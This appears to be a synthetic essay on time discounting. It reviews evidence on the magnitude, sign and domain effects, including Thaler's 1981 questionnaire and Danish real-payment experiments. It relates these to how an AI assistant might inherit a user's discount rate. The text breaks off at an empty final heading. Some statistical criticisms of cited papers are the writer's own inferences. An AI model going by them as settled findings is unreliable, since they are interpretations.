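# Whether people have a single discount rate: the effects of amount, sign and domain, and what an AI could inherit

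## What a discount rate is and what an AI would inherit

A discount rate measures how much less someone values an outcome for each year they have to wait for it. Economists use discount rates to describe saving and borrowing, and psychologists use them to study self-control and addiction. In four decades of experiments, people have shown different rates for small and large amounts, for gains and losses, and for money and health. These findings cast doubt on the idea that each person has a single discount rate, which is how both fields often speak of it.

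The doubt has practical consequences once an AI system chooses on someone's behalf. Suppose an assistant runs a user's affairs and has three decisions to make. A client offers her $250 now or a larger payment in a year. The city will accept $250 for a parking fine now or $300 in a year. A clinic can operate on her knee next month, or in a year with a surgeon whose patients recover better. All the assistant knows about her patience is that she values $250 now and $337.50 in a year equally, which implies a discount rate of 35 percent a year. At that rate, it should delay paying the fine, since $300 in a year is worth only about $222 to her today. It should also choose the earlier operation unless the better surgeon improves the result by more than 35 percent. She might disagree with both decisions. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, cite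 many studies in which a substantial share of people would rather take a loss at once than put it off.

### One choice, worked through

The 35 percent is a measured rate, the yearly return at which someone is indifferent between a sooner and a later outcome. Economists call it the required rate of return and compute it from two amounts and a delay. The discount function, which is harder to observe, is the weight a person gives to well-being at each delay, counting the present as 1. A weight of 0.8 at one year means that a pleasure a year from now counts four fifths as much as the same pleasure today. The discount rate is the speed at which this function falls. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) show in *Measuring Time Preferences* that the measured rate equals the discount rate only if people consume money the moment they receive it and each further dollar adds as much satisfaction as the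 last. Most experimenters have nevertheless treated the two rates as the same, and the example does too for the next few lines.

Two formulas dominate the field. The first is exponential discounting, in which value shrinks by the same proportion every year, so an amount A at a delay of t years is worth A/(1 + ρ)^t now, where ρ is the discount rate. The user is indifferent between 250 now and 337.50 in a year, so 250 = 337.50/(1 + ρ) and ρ is 0.35. With continuous compounding, the same choice gives a rate of ln(337.50/250), or about 0.30, so 30 percent in one paper and 35 percent in another may describe identical behaviour.

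Psychologists mostly prefer the hyperbolic formula V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the present value, A the outcome, D the delay and k a parameter that is higher for people who discount more steeply. According to *Delay Discounting of Monetary and Social Media Rewards*, it gives the best fit to most of the data. Here 250 = 337.50/(1 + k), and k is 0.35 as well. The match with ρ is an accident of the delay being exactly one year. Over ten years, the exponential user would want $5,027 in place of $250 and the hyperbolic user only $1,125. (The number also depends on the unit of time: with the delay in days, k is about 0.00096.)

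The hyperbola has a yearly rate that declines as the delay grows. This is a separate departure from the standard model, with its own large literature. It can be set aside here because someone whose rate declines with delay might still apply the same curve to money, fines and knees.

### Samuelson's model and the effects that do not fit it

The standard model comes from the economist Paul Samuelson's 1937 article "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson's aim was to construct a scale of satisfaction on which the distances between points are meaningful, as they are on a thermometer. He imagined a person spreading an income over time and made four assumptions about her. Her satisfaction at each moment depends on what she spends then, through a utility function that is fixed except for its unit and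 zero point. She discounts future satisfaction at a constant rate, which Samuelson adopted "for simplicity". She adds up the discounted satisfactions, and she chooses the spending plan with the highest total that her budget allows. An observer who knows the interest rate and the discount rate can then work back from the plan to the utility function.

In yearly steps, the total she maximises is

u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1 + ρ) + u(c₂)/(1 + ρ)² + …

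where c is what she consumes in each year and u the well-being it gives her. The rate ρ acts on u, and the source of the well-being makes no difference to it. A good dinner and a painless knee that would be equally welcome today must also be equally welcome five years off. Samuelson's own version contained only income at fixed prices, so the question of whether health and money share a rate did not arise in it. It arises as soon as c stands for everything a person consumes, as it does in modern use. Frederick and his co-authors point out what is at stake: if people discounted well-being from different sources at different rates, one would have to speak of "banana time preference" and "vacation time preference", and the general notion would be meaningless.

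Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises such a sum, and he denied any connection between the utility in his paper and welfare. Economists still adopted the model, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute this largely to the model's simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

Three regularities in measured rates are hard to reconcile with a single discount rate. The magnitude effect is that people discount smaller amounts more steeply than larger ones. The sign effect is that they discount gains more steeply than losses. The domain effect is that they discount different kinds of outcomes at different rates. Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer (2024), in *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, report that people consistently discount food, drugs and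 sex more steeply than money.

People who show these patterns mostly do not think they have made a mistake, even after someone points the pattern out, so an assistant may be wrong to treat the patterns as errors and correct them. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment in which respondents judged $10 and $1,000 either separately or in close succession. The gap between the rates for the two amounts was wider when respondents judged them in close succession. If respondents had believed in a single proper rate, seeing the questions together should have narrowed the gap. This evidence is only suggestive, because the pairing may also have led respondents to think the answers ought to differ.

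### Three claims in one phrase

"A person has one discount rate" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

1. The one-number claim: a single rate predicts the person's choices everywhere.
2. The one-function claim: a single discount function over well-being lies behind the person's different measured rates.
3. The one-trait claim: people who are patient in one context tend to be patient in others.

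The magnitude, sign and domain effects are direct evidence against the claim that a person has a single discount rate. The studies that Frederick and colleagues surveyed in 2002 are less direct evidence. Their estimates of the yearly rate ranged from minus 6 percent to infinity, and the range was not shrinking over time. Some of that spread comes from differences between people and between methods of asking, so it cannot all be variation within one person.

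The one-function claim is harder to test, because nobody observes well-being directly. Fievet cites Fishburn and Rubinstein's 1982 theorem that the same preferences over dated outcomes fit many different pairs of a discount rate and a utility function. The user's indifference between $250 and a later $337.50 is an example. If her satisfaction rises in proportion to the dollars, her continuous rate is 0.30. If it rises with the square root of the dollars, $337.50 is only 16 percent better than $250, and a rate of 0.15 explains the choice equally well. We therefore cannot tell whether there is a common discount function just by checking whether measured rates are equal.

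The one-trait claim compares people with one another. Three people might discount money at 10, 20 and 30 percent a year, and beer at 40, 80 and 120 percent respectively. The one-trait claim holds for them, since those who are more patient about money are also more patient about beer, but the one-number claim fails because each person has a different rate for each good. An assistant that applied a person's money rate to beer would underestimate the beer rate by a factor of four.

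Frederick and colleagues write that psychologists accept something as a trait when it stays fairly constant within a person, predicts behaviour across many situations, and shows up in different measures that correlate highly. Intelligence meets all three criteria tolerably well. Time preference did poorly in 2002, partly because nobody had followed the same people over time. Wölbert and Riedl (2013) later followed the same people in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* and found the measures remarkably stable. Their estimates also correlated with what people reported about their financial decisions, but were largely uncorrelated with decisions in other important areas of life. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* similarly reports that answers to a survey about hypothetical money were related to the finance part of a questionnaire on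 patient behaviour, but not to the parts on health and effort.

Correlations between measured rates in different domains are low too. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a review, describes a study by Chapman and Elstein in which the correlation between rates for money, health and vacations averaged 0.25. In later work by Chapman, the correlations between health and money were between 0.06 and 0.28, even when the outcomes had matching utility and were both gains or both losses. Cohen and colleagues report an experiment with real chocolate and money in which the rate for one accounted for 12 percent of the variation in the rate for the other.

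The best evidence that steep discounting is a trait comes from experiments like the one in *Impulsivity and cigarette smoking* (Friedel, DeHart and colleagues, 2014). In it, 32 smokers and 33 non-smokers did four tasks, in which the delayed reward was $100 in money or $100 worth of a favourite food, alcoholic drink or entertainment. People who discounted one reward steeply tended to discount the others steeply. But the tasks differed only in the reward, so some of the agreement may come from answering the same kind of question four times.

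Behaviour outside the laboratory is a harder test of whether people have a single discount rate. Bartels, Li and Bharti (2023) found that the correlations between time preference and real behaviours were mostly modest and varied widely between behaviours, and that experts on the subject overestimated them. But low correlations are only weak evidence against a common discount function. Frederick and colleagues point out that someone may skip exercise because she is busy earning money for her old age, or because she doubts that exercise works, and that neither reason reflects how she weighs her future well-being.

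### What an AI would take over

An artificial agent can have a discount rate that doesn't come from people. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, consider an agent that might run forever and tries to maximise the sum of its rewards. Without discounting, one unit of reward a year forever adds up to infinity, so a better plan and a worse one can have the same total. If each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, the total is 10 and the agent can compare plans. Discounting keeps the total finite and also makes the agent favour earlier rewards. The designer can choose 0.9 or 0.99, because the number isn't an estimate of how any person discounts.

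An AI inherits a time preference when it takes it from a principal, the person or body it acts for. It tries to weigh outcomes at different dates as the principal does, so it can misjudge the principal's preference. Current theory tends to treat this inheritance as simple. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that serves several principals at once, each with their own rewards and a single discount factor, the weight of one period relative to the period before. The agent maximises the sum of their discounted rewards. Its best strategy must depend on how many steps have passed, even if all the principals receive identical rewards, because their influence shifts over time. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the impatient principal's weight after ten steps is about 0.001 and the patient one's is 0.35.

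The factors in that sum could all belong to one person. A user who discounted money by one factor and health by another would present the agent with the same problem, and Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent can compute the best strategy efficiently. It is harder to find out what the rates are and which of them express a preference about time at all.

Frederick and colleagues distinguish time discounting, which covers every reason for caring less about a future consequence, from time preference, which is a preference for having well-being sooner. Suppose the user wants $337.50 next year mainly because she suspects that the client will go out of business. Her 35 percent rate then mostly reflects her belief about the client. An assistant that has seen the client's accounts should replace that belief with a better one. If an assistant estimates the risk of non-payment itself and then also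 applies her 35 percent, it counts that risk twice. Inflation and the prospect of being richer later also raise measured rates. Frederick and colleagues suspect that if all such influences were controlled for, many choices would imply much lower rates of time preference, possibly zero.

How much the assistant needs to assume depends on what it copies. To use 35 percent for the payment, the fine and the knee, it needs the one-number claim. To inherit her time preference in the strict sense, it needs the one-function claim and an account of how each option would affect her well-being at each date. The one-trait claim supports neither policy. Until the assistant has seen her make a choice about health, the claim can only help it guess her patience about health from what it knows of her and other people's patience about money. Such guesses are poor for an individual when the correlations are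 0.25.

The assistant could also try to learn the rate from the user's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from what it does, given an assumption about how it chooses. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that the designer must either assume a discount rate or fit one to the data, and warns that because people do not discount exponentially, a fitted rate may be an artifact of the method rather than part of the person's values. The same warning applies to variation across amounts and domains, because a program that fits one rate to the user's payments, fines and medical appointments will return a number even if she has no single rate.

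## Thaler's 1981 questionnaire and a model that explains it with one discount function

Economists usually trace the magnitude effect to a short questionnaire that Richard Thaler reported in *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981). He asked people, most of them students, to imagine that they had won a lottery prize and could take it now or wait for a larger amount. For each prize and delay, they wrote down the amount that would make waiting just as attractive. In another version, they imagined that they had a traffic fine and wrote down what they would pay if they could put it off. Nobody won or lost real money, and Thaler had only about twenty usable answers for each version.

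*Intertemporal Choice and the Magnitude Effect* (Noor 2010) quotes the one-year medians for prizes of three sizes. *Exponential discounting anomalies* (Collins) and *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Standard Model* (Noor 2009) give further medians for the smallest prize. The rates in the table assume continuous compounding, so the 139 percent is ln(60/15).

| Prize now | Delay | Median amount wanted | Yearly rate |
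|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 1 month | $20 | 345% |
| $15 | 3 months | $30 | 277% |
| $15 | 1 year | $60 (another version: $50) | 139% (120%) |
| $15 | 3 years | $100 | 63% |
| $15 | 10 years | $100 | 19% |
| $250 | 1 year | $350 | 34% |
| $3,000 | 1 year | $4,000 | 29% |

To wait a year, respondents wanted a simple return of 300 percent on the $15 prize, 40 percent on the $250 prize and 33 percent on the $3,000 prize. Nearly all of the drop is between the two smaller prizes. Rates were much lower for fines than for prizes, which is the sign effect.

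These are rough figures. One group wanted $100 after three years in place of $15 now, and another group wanted the same $100 after ten years, despite the extra seven-year wait. The groups were small and people answered in round numbers, so a median can easily be off by $10 or $20. But if the median for $15 had been $30 instead of $60, the one-year rate would still have been 69 percent, twice the rate for $250. Inflation in the United States was above 10 percent at the time and may have raised every rate in the table, but by about the same amount. The effect also appears when experimenters pay participants real money, although Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2011), in *Discounting Behavior and the Magnitude Effect*, found only a small one among Danish adults.

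### Why diminishing utility does not help

One might expect the curvature of utility to explain the pattern, since a second thousand dollars usually adds less to a person's well-being than the first. In fact it makes the pattern harder to explain. Let a person spend B in any case, both now and in a year, and let D be the weight she gives to well-being a year away. She is indifferent between x now and y in a year when

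u(B + x) − u(B) = D[u(B + y) − u(B)].

For very small amounts, u is nearly a straight line and she wants y = x/D. For larger amounts, the last dollars of y add less to u than the first ones, so y has to be larger in proportion to x. If u is the logarithm, B is $3,000 and D is 0.8, she wants $18.76 for $15, $316 for $250 and $4,135 for $3,000. Those are yearly returns of 25, 26 and 38 percent. She discounts the largest amount most steeply, the reverse of what Thaler found. The details differ for other concave functions (functions that flatten as they rise), but she never discounts any amount less steeply than the very smallest.

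The argument depends on B staying the same. A student who is short of money now and expects a salary later has reason to want money early even if she gives future well-being its full weight. Noor calculated how much her spending would have to rise to account for Thaler's answers about $15, which depends on how fast utility flattens. With a curvature estimated from national consumption data, she need only expect to spend $1.40 a month more in a year's time. With the much gentler curvature inferred from people's choice of car-insurance deductibles, the figure is $371. The point is a good one for Noor's purpose, which was to explain why rates fall with delay, but it does not explain the effect of amount. With any of the curvatures he tried, someone who is indifferent between $15 now and $50 in a year would not give up $250 now for any amount in a year, because her utility levels off too soon.

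In his later paper, Noor proved a result that holds whatever she expects to spend. Suppose her utility is concave and she is indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year. An average dollar of the $15 is then worth as much to her as four average dollars of the $60. Giving up a dollar of her present spending would lose her at least as much utility as an average dollar of the $15 would add. Once she has the $60 coming, a further dollar next year is worth no more to her than an average dollar of the $60. So she won't give up a dollar now for four more next year. By the same reasoning, if she already had $60 on its way, she would refuse to pay $3,000 today for $12,000 in a year, which few people would do.

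### One discount function and an unusual value function

Loewenstein and Prelec (1992), in *Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice*, kept a single discount function and changed what it multiplies. They borrowed from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of choice under risk, the idea that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and not by their total wealth. A value function v turns each gain or loss into felt value, with v(0) = 0. A person is indifferent between x now and y after a delay t when

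v(x) = v(y)φ(t),

where φ is her discount function. It is the same for every amount and for gains and losses alike. Loewenstein and Prelec gave it the form φ(t) = (1 + αt)^(−β/α), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and which approaches the exponential as α approaches 0. In this division of labour φ accounts for the effect of delay, and v has to account for everything to do with amount and sign.

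al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2005), in *A Note On The Loewenstein-Prelec Theory Of Intertemporal Choice*, set out what that requires. Suppose that x now and y at time t are equally good, and multiply both by the same number a, greater than 1. The magnitude effect means that she now prefers to wait, so v(ax) < v(ay)φ(t). Since φ(t) = v(x)/v(y), it follows that

v(ay)/v(ax) > v(y)/v(x).

In other words, the same percentage increase in the amount must bring a larger percentage increase in value when the amounts are large. Economists call the ratio of these two percentages, for a very small increase, the elasticity of v, and in symbols it is xv′(x)/v(x). The magnitude effect requires an elasticity that rises with the amount. (al-Nowaihi and Dhami concluded in 2005 that it must fall, and that Loewenstein and Prelec had made a mistake, but the inequality above, which is their own, implies that it rises.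 al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009), in *A value function that explains the magnitude and sign effects*, later supplied a function whose elasticity does rise.)

Thaler's medians show how much the elasticity of the value function must rise with the amount. Suppose one person gave all three one-year answers and φ is 0.8 at one year. For $60 in a year to be as good as $15 now, $60 must have 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the value of $15. The average elasticity between the two amounts is therefore ln 1.25/ln 4, or about 0.16. Between $250 and $350 it is ln 1.25/ln 1.4, or 0.66, and between $3,000 and $4,000 it is 0.78. Making a prize a quarter more valuable thus takes four times the money at $15 but only a third more at $3,000. With a value function of that shape, one discount function fits all three answers exactly.

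The shape is unusual. The power function that economists often use for v, such as x^0.88, has the same elasticity everywhere, so it implies the same measured rate for every amount. The logarithmic function in the example above has an elasticity that falls as the amount grows. With φ at 0.8, v also cannot be concave for all gains, which prospect theory assumes it is. Somewhere between $15 and $350, a further dollar must add more value than an earlier one did. A φ above about 0.81 avoids this but lowers the elasticity at every amount.

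It is also hard to believe that $60 is worth only a quarter more than $15 to anybody. If the same function governed a person's choices between gambles, and she weighed probabilities in the ordinary way, she would take $15 for certain over a three-in-four chance of $60. Value may work differently in choices over time, as Loewenstein and Prelec's defenders can reply, but the measurements so far suggest that it curves less there than in gambles, when the defense needs it to curve more. Cheung, an economist at the University of Sydney, estimated utility from choices over time and found it far closer to a straight line than utility in gambles, so correcting discount rates for it made only a modest difference.

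Noor's theorem is a weaker objection to Loewenstein and Prelec's model than it looks, because it concerns people who evaluate their total consumption, while people in the model evaluate changes. Someone who expects $60 next year may come to regard it as normal, and would then evaluate the next offer as a change from that new reference point. But this reply needs a theory of when the reference point moves, and the answers to Thaler's questionnaire don't provide one.

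His answers also don't establish that the discount function's value is 0.8. If φ is 0.9, the model fits equally well with elasticities of 0.08, 0.31 and 0.37. The data determine only the ratios between the elasticities. The model therefore shows that his answers are consistent with a single discount function, but it doesn't identify that function.

### The sign effect in the same model

If she is indifferent between gaining x now and gaining y later, the sign effect means that she would rather lose x now than lose y later. The ratio of y's felt value to x's must therefore be greater for losses than for gains, so the value function must be more elastic for losses.

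Loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, is the finding that a loss weighs more heavily than a gain of the same size. It can't by itself explain why people discount gains and losses at different rates. If every loss counts double, a fine today and a fine next year both count double, so the factor cancels when the two are compared.

The model has difficulty fitting choices about both gains and losses with a single φ. Suppose a person would need $350 in a year to give up $250 now, but would pay no more than $275 in a year to put off a $250 fine. If φ is 0.8, the elasticity for losses has to be ln 1.25/ln 1.1, or 2.3. An elasticity above 1 means that each further dollar of the fine hurts more than the average dollar before it, whereas in prospect theory people become less sensitive as losses grow. Raising φ to 0.95 lowers the elasticity for losses to 0.54, which is below 1 as prospect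 theory requires. But it also lowers the elasticity between the $250 and $350 prizes to 0.15, so that $350 is only 5 percent better than $250.

The model also cannot explain why many people would rather take a loss at once than put it off. As long as φ is below 1, the later loss has the smaller present weight, whatever the value function. Explaining this preference requires something outside the model, such as the unpleasantness of waiting for a loss.

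### Two rivals

Noor located the effect of amount in discounting itself. In his model the value of an amount m at time t is

U(m, t) = δ(m)^t · u(m),

where δ(m) is a yearly discount factor that depends on the amount. If u(m) is simply m, Thaler's medians give δ = 0.25 for $60, 0.71 for $350 and 0.75 for $4,000. Noor offers two reasons why people might really discount in this way. They may think harder about the future when more is at stake, or they may have more self-control then. He did not have to assume that δ rises with the amount. If a smaller reward had the higher factor, a long enough common delay would make it better than a larger reward on the same date, and nobody prefers less money to more.

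The same model accounts for preference reversals that psychologists usually attribute to hyperbolic discounting. Someone may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. In Noor's model, two apples lose value more slowly with delay than one apple, so they become relatively more attractive as both options move further into the future. He proves that any choices between single dated rewards that fit the hyperbolic formula also fit his own. He also points out that δ might stop rising once the amount is large enough. The reversals would then disappear for large stakes, and experiments with small ones would give an exaggerated picture of how people save or borrow.

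Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter (2009), in *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs*, proposed something plainer. Waiting at all has a fixed cost b, whatever the amount. A payment y at any future time t is worth

y · exp(−rt) − b

now, so the discount factor for each dollar is exp(−rt) − b/y. The second term is large when y is small and fades as y grows, and that produces the magnitude effect while r stays the same.

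Benhabib and colleagues tested the idea on 27 undergraduates at New York University, who stated which immediate and later amounts they valued equally, for payments of up to $100 and delays of three days to six months. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters acted on one randomly chosen answer in each session. They sent later payments by cheque to campus mailboxes, which spared the students a trip. Estimates of r ran to thousands of percent for 17 students when the model had no fixed cost, and adding one brought them below 100 percent for 15. The cost averaged about $4 and differed reliably from zero for every student for whom the estimation worked. The researchers then added a proportional penalty on all future payments, the usual way of modelling a bias towards the present, but it hardly improved the fit.

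Thaler's respondents fit the formula surprisingly well. Their answers about $15 and $3,000 determine both unknowns, a yearly factor of 0.758 and a fixed cost of about $30. These two numbers imply a demand of $370 for the $250 prize, and the median was $350. But the fixed cost seems too large, especially since dollars were worth more in 1981. If it were $4, respondents would have wanted about $25 in a year for the $15 prize instead of $60. Perhaps people exaggerate the inconvenience of waiting when the wait is imaginary, but neither experiment can settle that.

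| Prize now | Wanted in a year | Elasticity of v if φ = 0.8 | δ if u(m) = m | Wanted if waiting costs about $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $60 | 0.16 | 0.25 | $60 |
| $250 | $350 | 0.66 | 0.71 | $370 |
| $3,000 | $4,000 | 0.78 | 0.75 | $4,000 |

The first two models have a free parameter for each row, so their perfect fit is not evidence for them. The third has two parameters for three rows, so it isn't guaranteed to fit.

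A fixed cost can look much like a rising elasticity. Suppose that winning anything is worth a constant c on top of the money, so that v(x) = x + c. The elasticity of this function is x/(x + c), which rises from 0 towards 1 as x grows, and a person with this function behaves as if waiting cost her (1 − φ)c. That cost grows with the delay, whereas the fixed cost b is the same for three days as for six months. Benhabib and colleagues estimated a formula that includes both cases as extremes, and the result was close to the fixed cost.

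How an assistant should act depends on which model is right, even where all of them predict the same choices. If Noor's model is right, the person cares less about the future in small matters, and an assistant that adopts the person's preferences should be impatient in small matters too. If the fixed-cost model is right, most of the person's impatience about $15 comes from having to remember and chase a payment. The assistant can do both, so it should drop the $30 fixed cost and apply the same discount factor of about 0.76 to every amount.

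Suppose 200 customers each owe a shop owner $15, and each offers to pay $30 instead if she waits a year. Thaler's median respondent wanted $60 in a year to give up $15 now, so an assistant that applied this preference to each offer separately would decline them all and collect $3,000 now. Taken together, the offers amount to a choice between $3,000 now and $6,000 in a year, and the median respondent would have waited for $4,000. An assistant therefore can't rely on a discount rate measured on small amounts until someone decides which payments count as one amount. People seldom face this question because they make few such decisions in a day, but software could make thousands.

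### A test that does not depend on curvature

All of these models can fit Thaler's medians because each answer depends on both how people value money and how they discount time. Ericson and Noor avoided this problem in *Delay Functions as the Foundation of Time Preference* (2022, first circulated in 2015) by holding the amounts fixed and asking only about dates.

Suppose that someone would wait up to ten weeks for $100 in preference to $50 now. If one discount function D applies to all amounts, then u(50) = D(10)u(100). Next, move the $50 to week t and find the latest week T at which $100 is still as good. This gives D(t)u(50) = D(T)u(100). Substituting the first equation into the second leaves

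D(t)D(10) = D(T),

and utility has dropped out. It makes no difference how the value of $50 compares with that of $100, or what curve runs between them.

If D is exponential, T is t + 10, so for each week the $50 is delayed, she will wait exactly one more week for the $100. If D is the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), T is 10 + (1 + 10k)t. If she will wait 1.2 more weeks for the $100 for each week the $50 is delayed, k is 0.02. Suppose the questions are repeated with $90 in place of the $50, and she would wait only three weeks for the $100 rather than take the $90 now. With the same k, she should wait 1.06 more weeks for the $100 for each week the $90 is delayed. If her answers give a clearly different figure, no single hyperbola fits them.

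Ericson and Noor put such questions to 100 Americans through an online survey company. Each respondent completed thirty lists of choices between $100 and a smaller, earlier amount, with five smaller amounts from $50 to $90 and six dates from now to 24 weeks away. The rewards were Amazon gift certificates, and one respondent in ten received an option they had chosen. Ericson and Noor had to exclude 26 people whose choices on some list were inconsistent, and another 34 who always waited for the $100 on some list, so their limit was unknown. That left 40 fairly impatient people.

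When Ericson and Noor assumed that each of these 40 people used a single discount function, the typical value of k was practically zero, and most of them looked like exponential discounters. But a model that let discounting vary with the amount fitted significantly better for 27 of them (68 percent). That model also allowed for a distorted sense of time, which might have improved its fit. The share was 70 percent when both models allowed for the distortion and 58 percent when neither did.

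Ericson and Noor also checked whether a fixed cost of waiting could explain their results. If both payments are in the future, the cost applies to both and cancels out, so someone who differs from the standard model only in having such a cost should pass the test once choices with immediate payments are removed. Ericson and Noor removed those choices and still rejected a single discount function for 64 to 69 percent of participants. A fixed cost may well help explain Thaler's $15 answers, but it can't explain these rejections.

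The 27 people who failed are a minority of the 100, and the patient respondents might have passed if the lists had gone far enough to test them. The statistical method also treats each person's thirty answers as independent readings of a curve, so someone who grew tired, or who repeated an earlier answer to save effort, could fail for that reason alone. But the amounts ran only from $50 to $100, a far narrower range than Thaler's, and a wider range would probably produce more failures. There is less evidence that the failures take the form Noor's model predicts. Across the group, people discounted smaller amounts more steeply, but the trend was significant only at the 10 percent level, and only after Ericson and Noor excluded one extreme respondent.

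Loewenstein and Prelec's solution doesn't work for people who truly fail the test. The test allows for every value function, including one with rising elasticity, and Ericson and Noor rejected the discount function that Loewenstein and Prelec proposed, among others. An unusual value function can explain Thaler's medians, but not why postponing $50 and postponing $90 affect the same person in ways that no single discount function can match.

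The one-function claim is about well-being, though, whereas the test used gift certificates and assumes that $50 would be equally welcome in any week. Someone who is short of money until her pay arrives in week two will value a payment in week one unusually highly. Her answers will then jump where Ericson and Noor's fitted curves are smooth, so she may fail the test even though she discounts well-being by one function throughout. Noor had made the general point in 2009 that choices between dated payments cannot refute even exponential discounting unless the observer knows how the person's need for money changes over time.

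This protects the claim by making it harder to test, since changing needs could explain almost any pattern of answers. The explanation is weak until someone checks it against her actual paydays and bills. Neither Thaler nor Ericson and Noor had that information about their respondents, but an assistant that ran her accounts would.

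## The effect of amount when Danish adults choose between real payments

Thaler's students answered a questionnaire about imaginary prizes, but in the autumn of 2009 Andersen and colleagues asked a similar question with real money. They invited a random sample of Danish adults to hotel meeting rooms around the country, and 198 of those who came chose between an immediate payment and a larger, later one. The immediate payment was 1,500 kroner (then about $300) for 89 people and 3,000 kroner for 109. If people discount smaller amounts more steeply, the 1,500-kroner group should have demanded a higher return for waiting.

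Each person chose forty times between two stated amounts, one paid later than the other. The choices covered four delays, which the experimenters drew at random from a range of two weeks to a year. The later payment included interest at a yearly rate of between 5 and 50 percent, so a choice over twelve months might be between 3,000 kroner now and 3,300 later. Each person had a one-in-ten chance of receiving the payment they had chosen in one of the forty choices. Those who had to wait got written confirmation from Copenhagen Business School that the money was in an account at Denmark's largest bank, which would transfer it on the promised date. A one-in-ten chance is a weaker incentive than certain payment, but the same researchers found no significant difference in the answers when they varied the chance from 10 to 100 percent.

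### Allowing for the curvature of utility

To get from measured rates to discount rates, Andersen and colleagues needed to know how much each further krone was worth to people, so they also asked everyone to choose between lotteries. In one pair, lottery A paid 1,600 or 2,000 kroner with equal chances and lottery B paid 100 or 3,850. B pays 175 kroner more on average. Someone who still prefers A is giving up money for safety, and the standard theory of choice under risk explains this by diminishing utility. The experimenters assumed the utility function

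U(y) = y^(1−r)/(1−r),

where r is 0 if utility is a straight line and rises as it becomes more curved. If a person is indifferent between M now and N after t years, her discount rate δ follows from

(1 + δ)^t = [U(ω + N) − U(ω)] / [U(ω + M) − U(ω)],

where ω is what she spends in a day anyway. The experimenters put ω at 130 kroner, from Danish household statistics, and estimated an average r of about 0.5.

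With r at 0.5, someone indifferent between 3,000 kroner now and 3,300 in a year has a discount rate of 5.9 percent instead of 10, and someone indifferent between 1,500 and 1,650 has a rate of 6.3 percent. Correcting for curvature therefore lowers the rate slightly more for the larger amount, and it can produce a small magnitude effect where the measured rates show none. Curvature alone would make people demand a higher return on larger amounts, as in the logarithmic example above, so anyone who demands the same return on both must be more patient about the larger one.

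The correction also depends on the assumption that utility has the same shape in gambles and in choices over time. If Cheung is right that utility is much closer to linear in choices over time, the corrected rates are too low and the uncorrected ones are more accurate.

### The results, and how they changed

Andersen and colleagues circulated a draft in 2011 and revised the estimates before *Economica* accepted the paper in 2013. The table gives both sets of estimates, in percent a year.

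| Version | Choices | Utility | Median, 1,500 kr | Median, 3,000 kr | Mean, 1,500 kr | Mean, 3,000 kr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Now or later | Curved | 6.6 | 4.3 | 15.9 | 9.9 |
| 2011 | Now or later | Straight | 12.7 | 12.3 | 28.1 | 24.4 |
| 2013 | Now or later | Curved | 7.7 | 8.0 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| 2013 | Now or later | Straight | 11.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 | 24.9 |
| 2013 | Both payments delayed | Curved | 10.7 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 14.2 |
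| 2013 | All choices together | Curved | 10.2 | 7.3 | 15.1 | 11.6 |

In the 2013 figures for choices between now and later, the median discount rates are slightly higher for the larger amount, the opposite of a magnitude effect, while the means are slightly lower. Most Danes had low rates and a few had very high ones, so the means depend heavily on those few, and Andersen and colleagues prefer the medians. The raw choices don't support a magnitude effect either. At interest rates between 10 and 45 percent, the people offered 3,000 kroner took the immediate payment more often than the people offered 1,500.

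These rates are low for the field. In *Individual Discount Rates*, Matousek, Havranek and Irsova pooled the experimental estimates and found an average of 33 percent a year, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. They also found that student samples give systematically different results from broader ones.

The last two rows of the table involve a front-end delay. For 215 other participants, the earlier payment was 30 days away, so neither option had the convenience or certainty of cash in hand. Andersen and colleagues reported in a 2011 draft that the magnitude effect disappeared completely once they added these choices. The draft gave medians of 13 percent for both amounts and means of 5.4 and 6.4 percent. The mean should be above the median in a distribution with a long tail of high rates, so the draft almost certainly swapped the two. In the revised paper,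 *Discounting Behaviour and the Magnitude Effect* (2013), the combined choices gave a lower mean and median rate for the larger amount, and the abstract describes the effect as statistically significant but much smaller than others had claimed.

The experiment probably could not detect an effect of that size. Assuming linear utility, rates within each group had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, so the averages of groups of 89 and 109 people would typically differ by about 4 points by chance. Andersen and colleagues report the 1.2-point difference between the uncorrected means as significant (p < 0.001), presumably because they compared the fitted distributions as if each were a very large sample. By the usual calculation, doubling the amount could do anything from raising the rate by 7 points to lowering it by 9 points, a reduction of a third.

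The estimates also depend on the statistical model. The median of a combined group must lie between the medians of its parts, but for 3,000 kroner the parts have medians of 8.0 and 10.6 percent, while the estimate for the whole is 7.3 percent. The researchers assumed a particular family of shapes for the distribution of rates, and the choice of shape evidently changes the estimates by more than the effect they were looking for. (The introduction and conclusion of the 2013 manuscript give different medians, 4.2 and 3.5 percent.) The estimates in the companion paper varied too. *Discounting Behavior* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) put the average rate of all 413 participants at 9 percent, but a draft by Andersen and colleagues three years earlier had put it at 5.6 percent.

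### Could rounding explain the larger effects?

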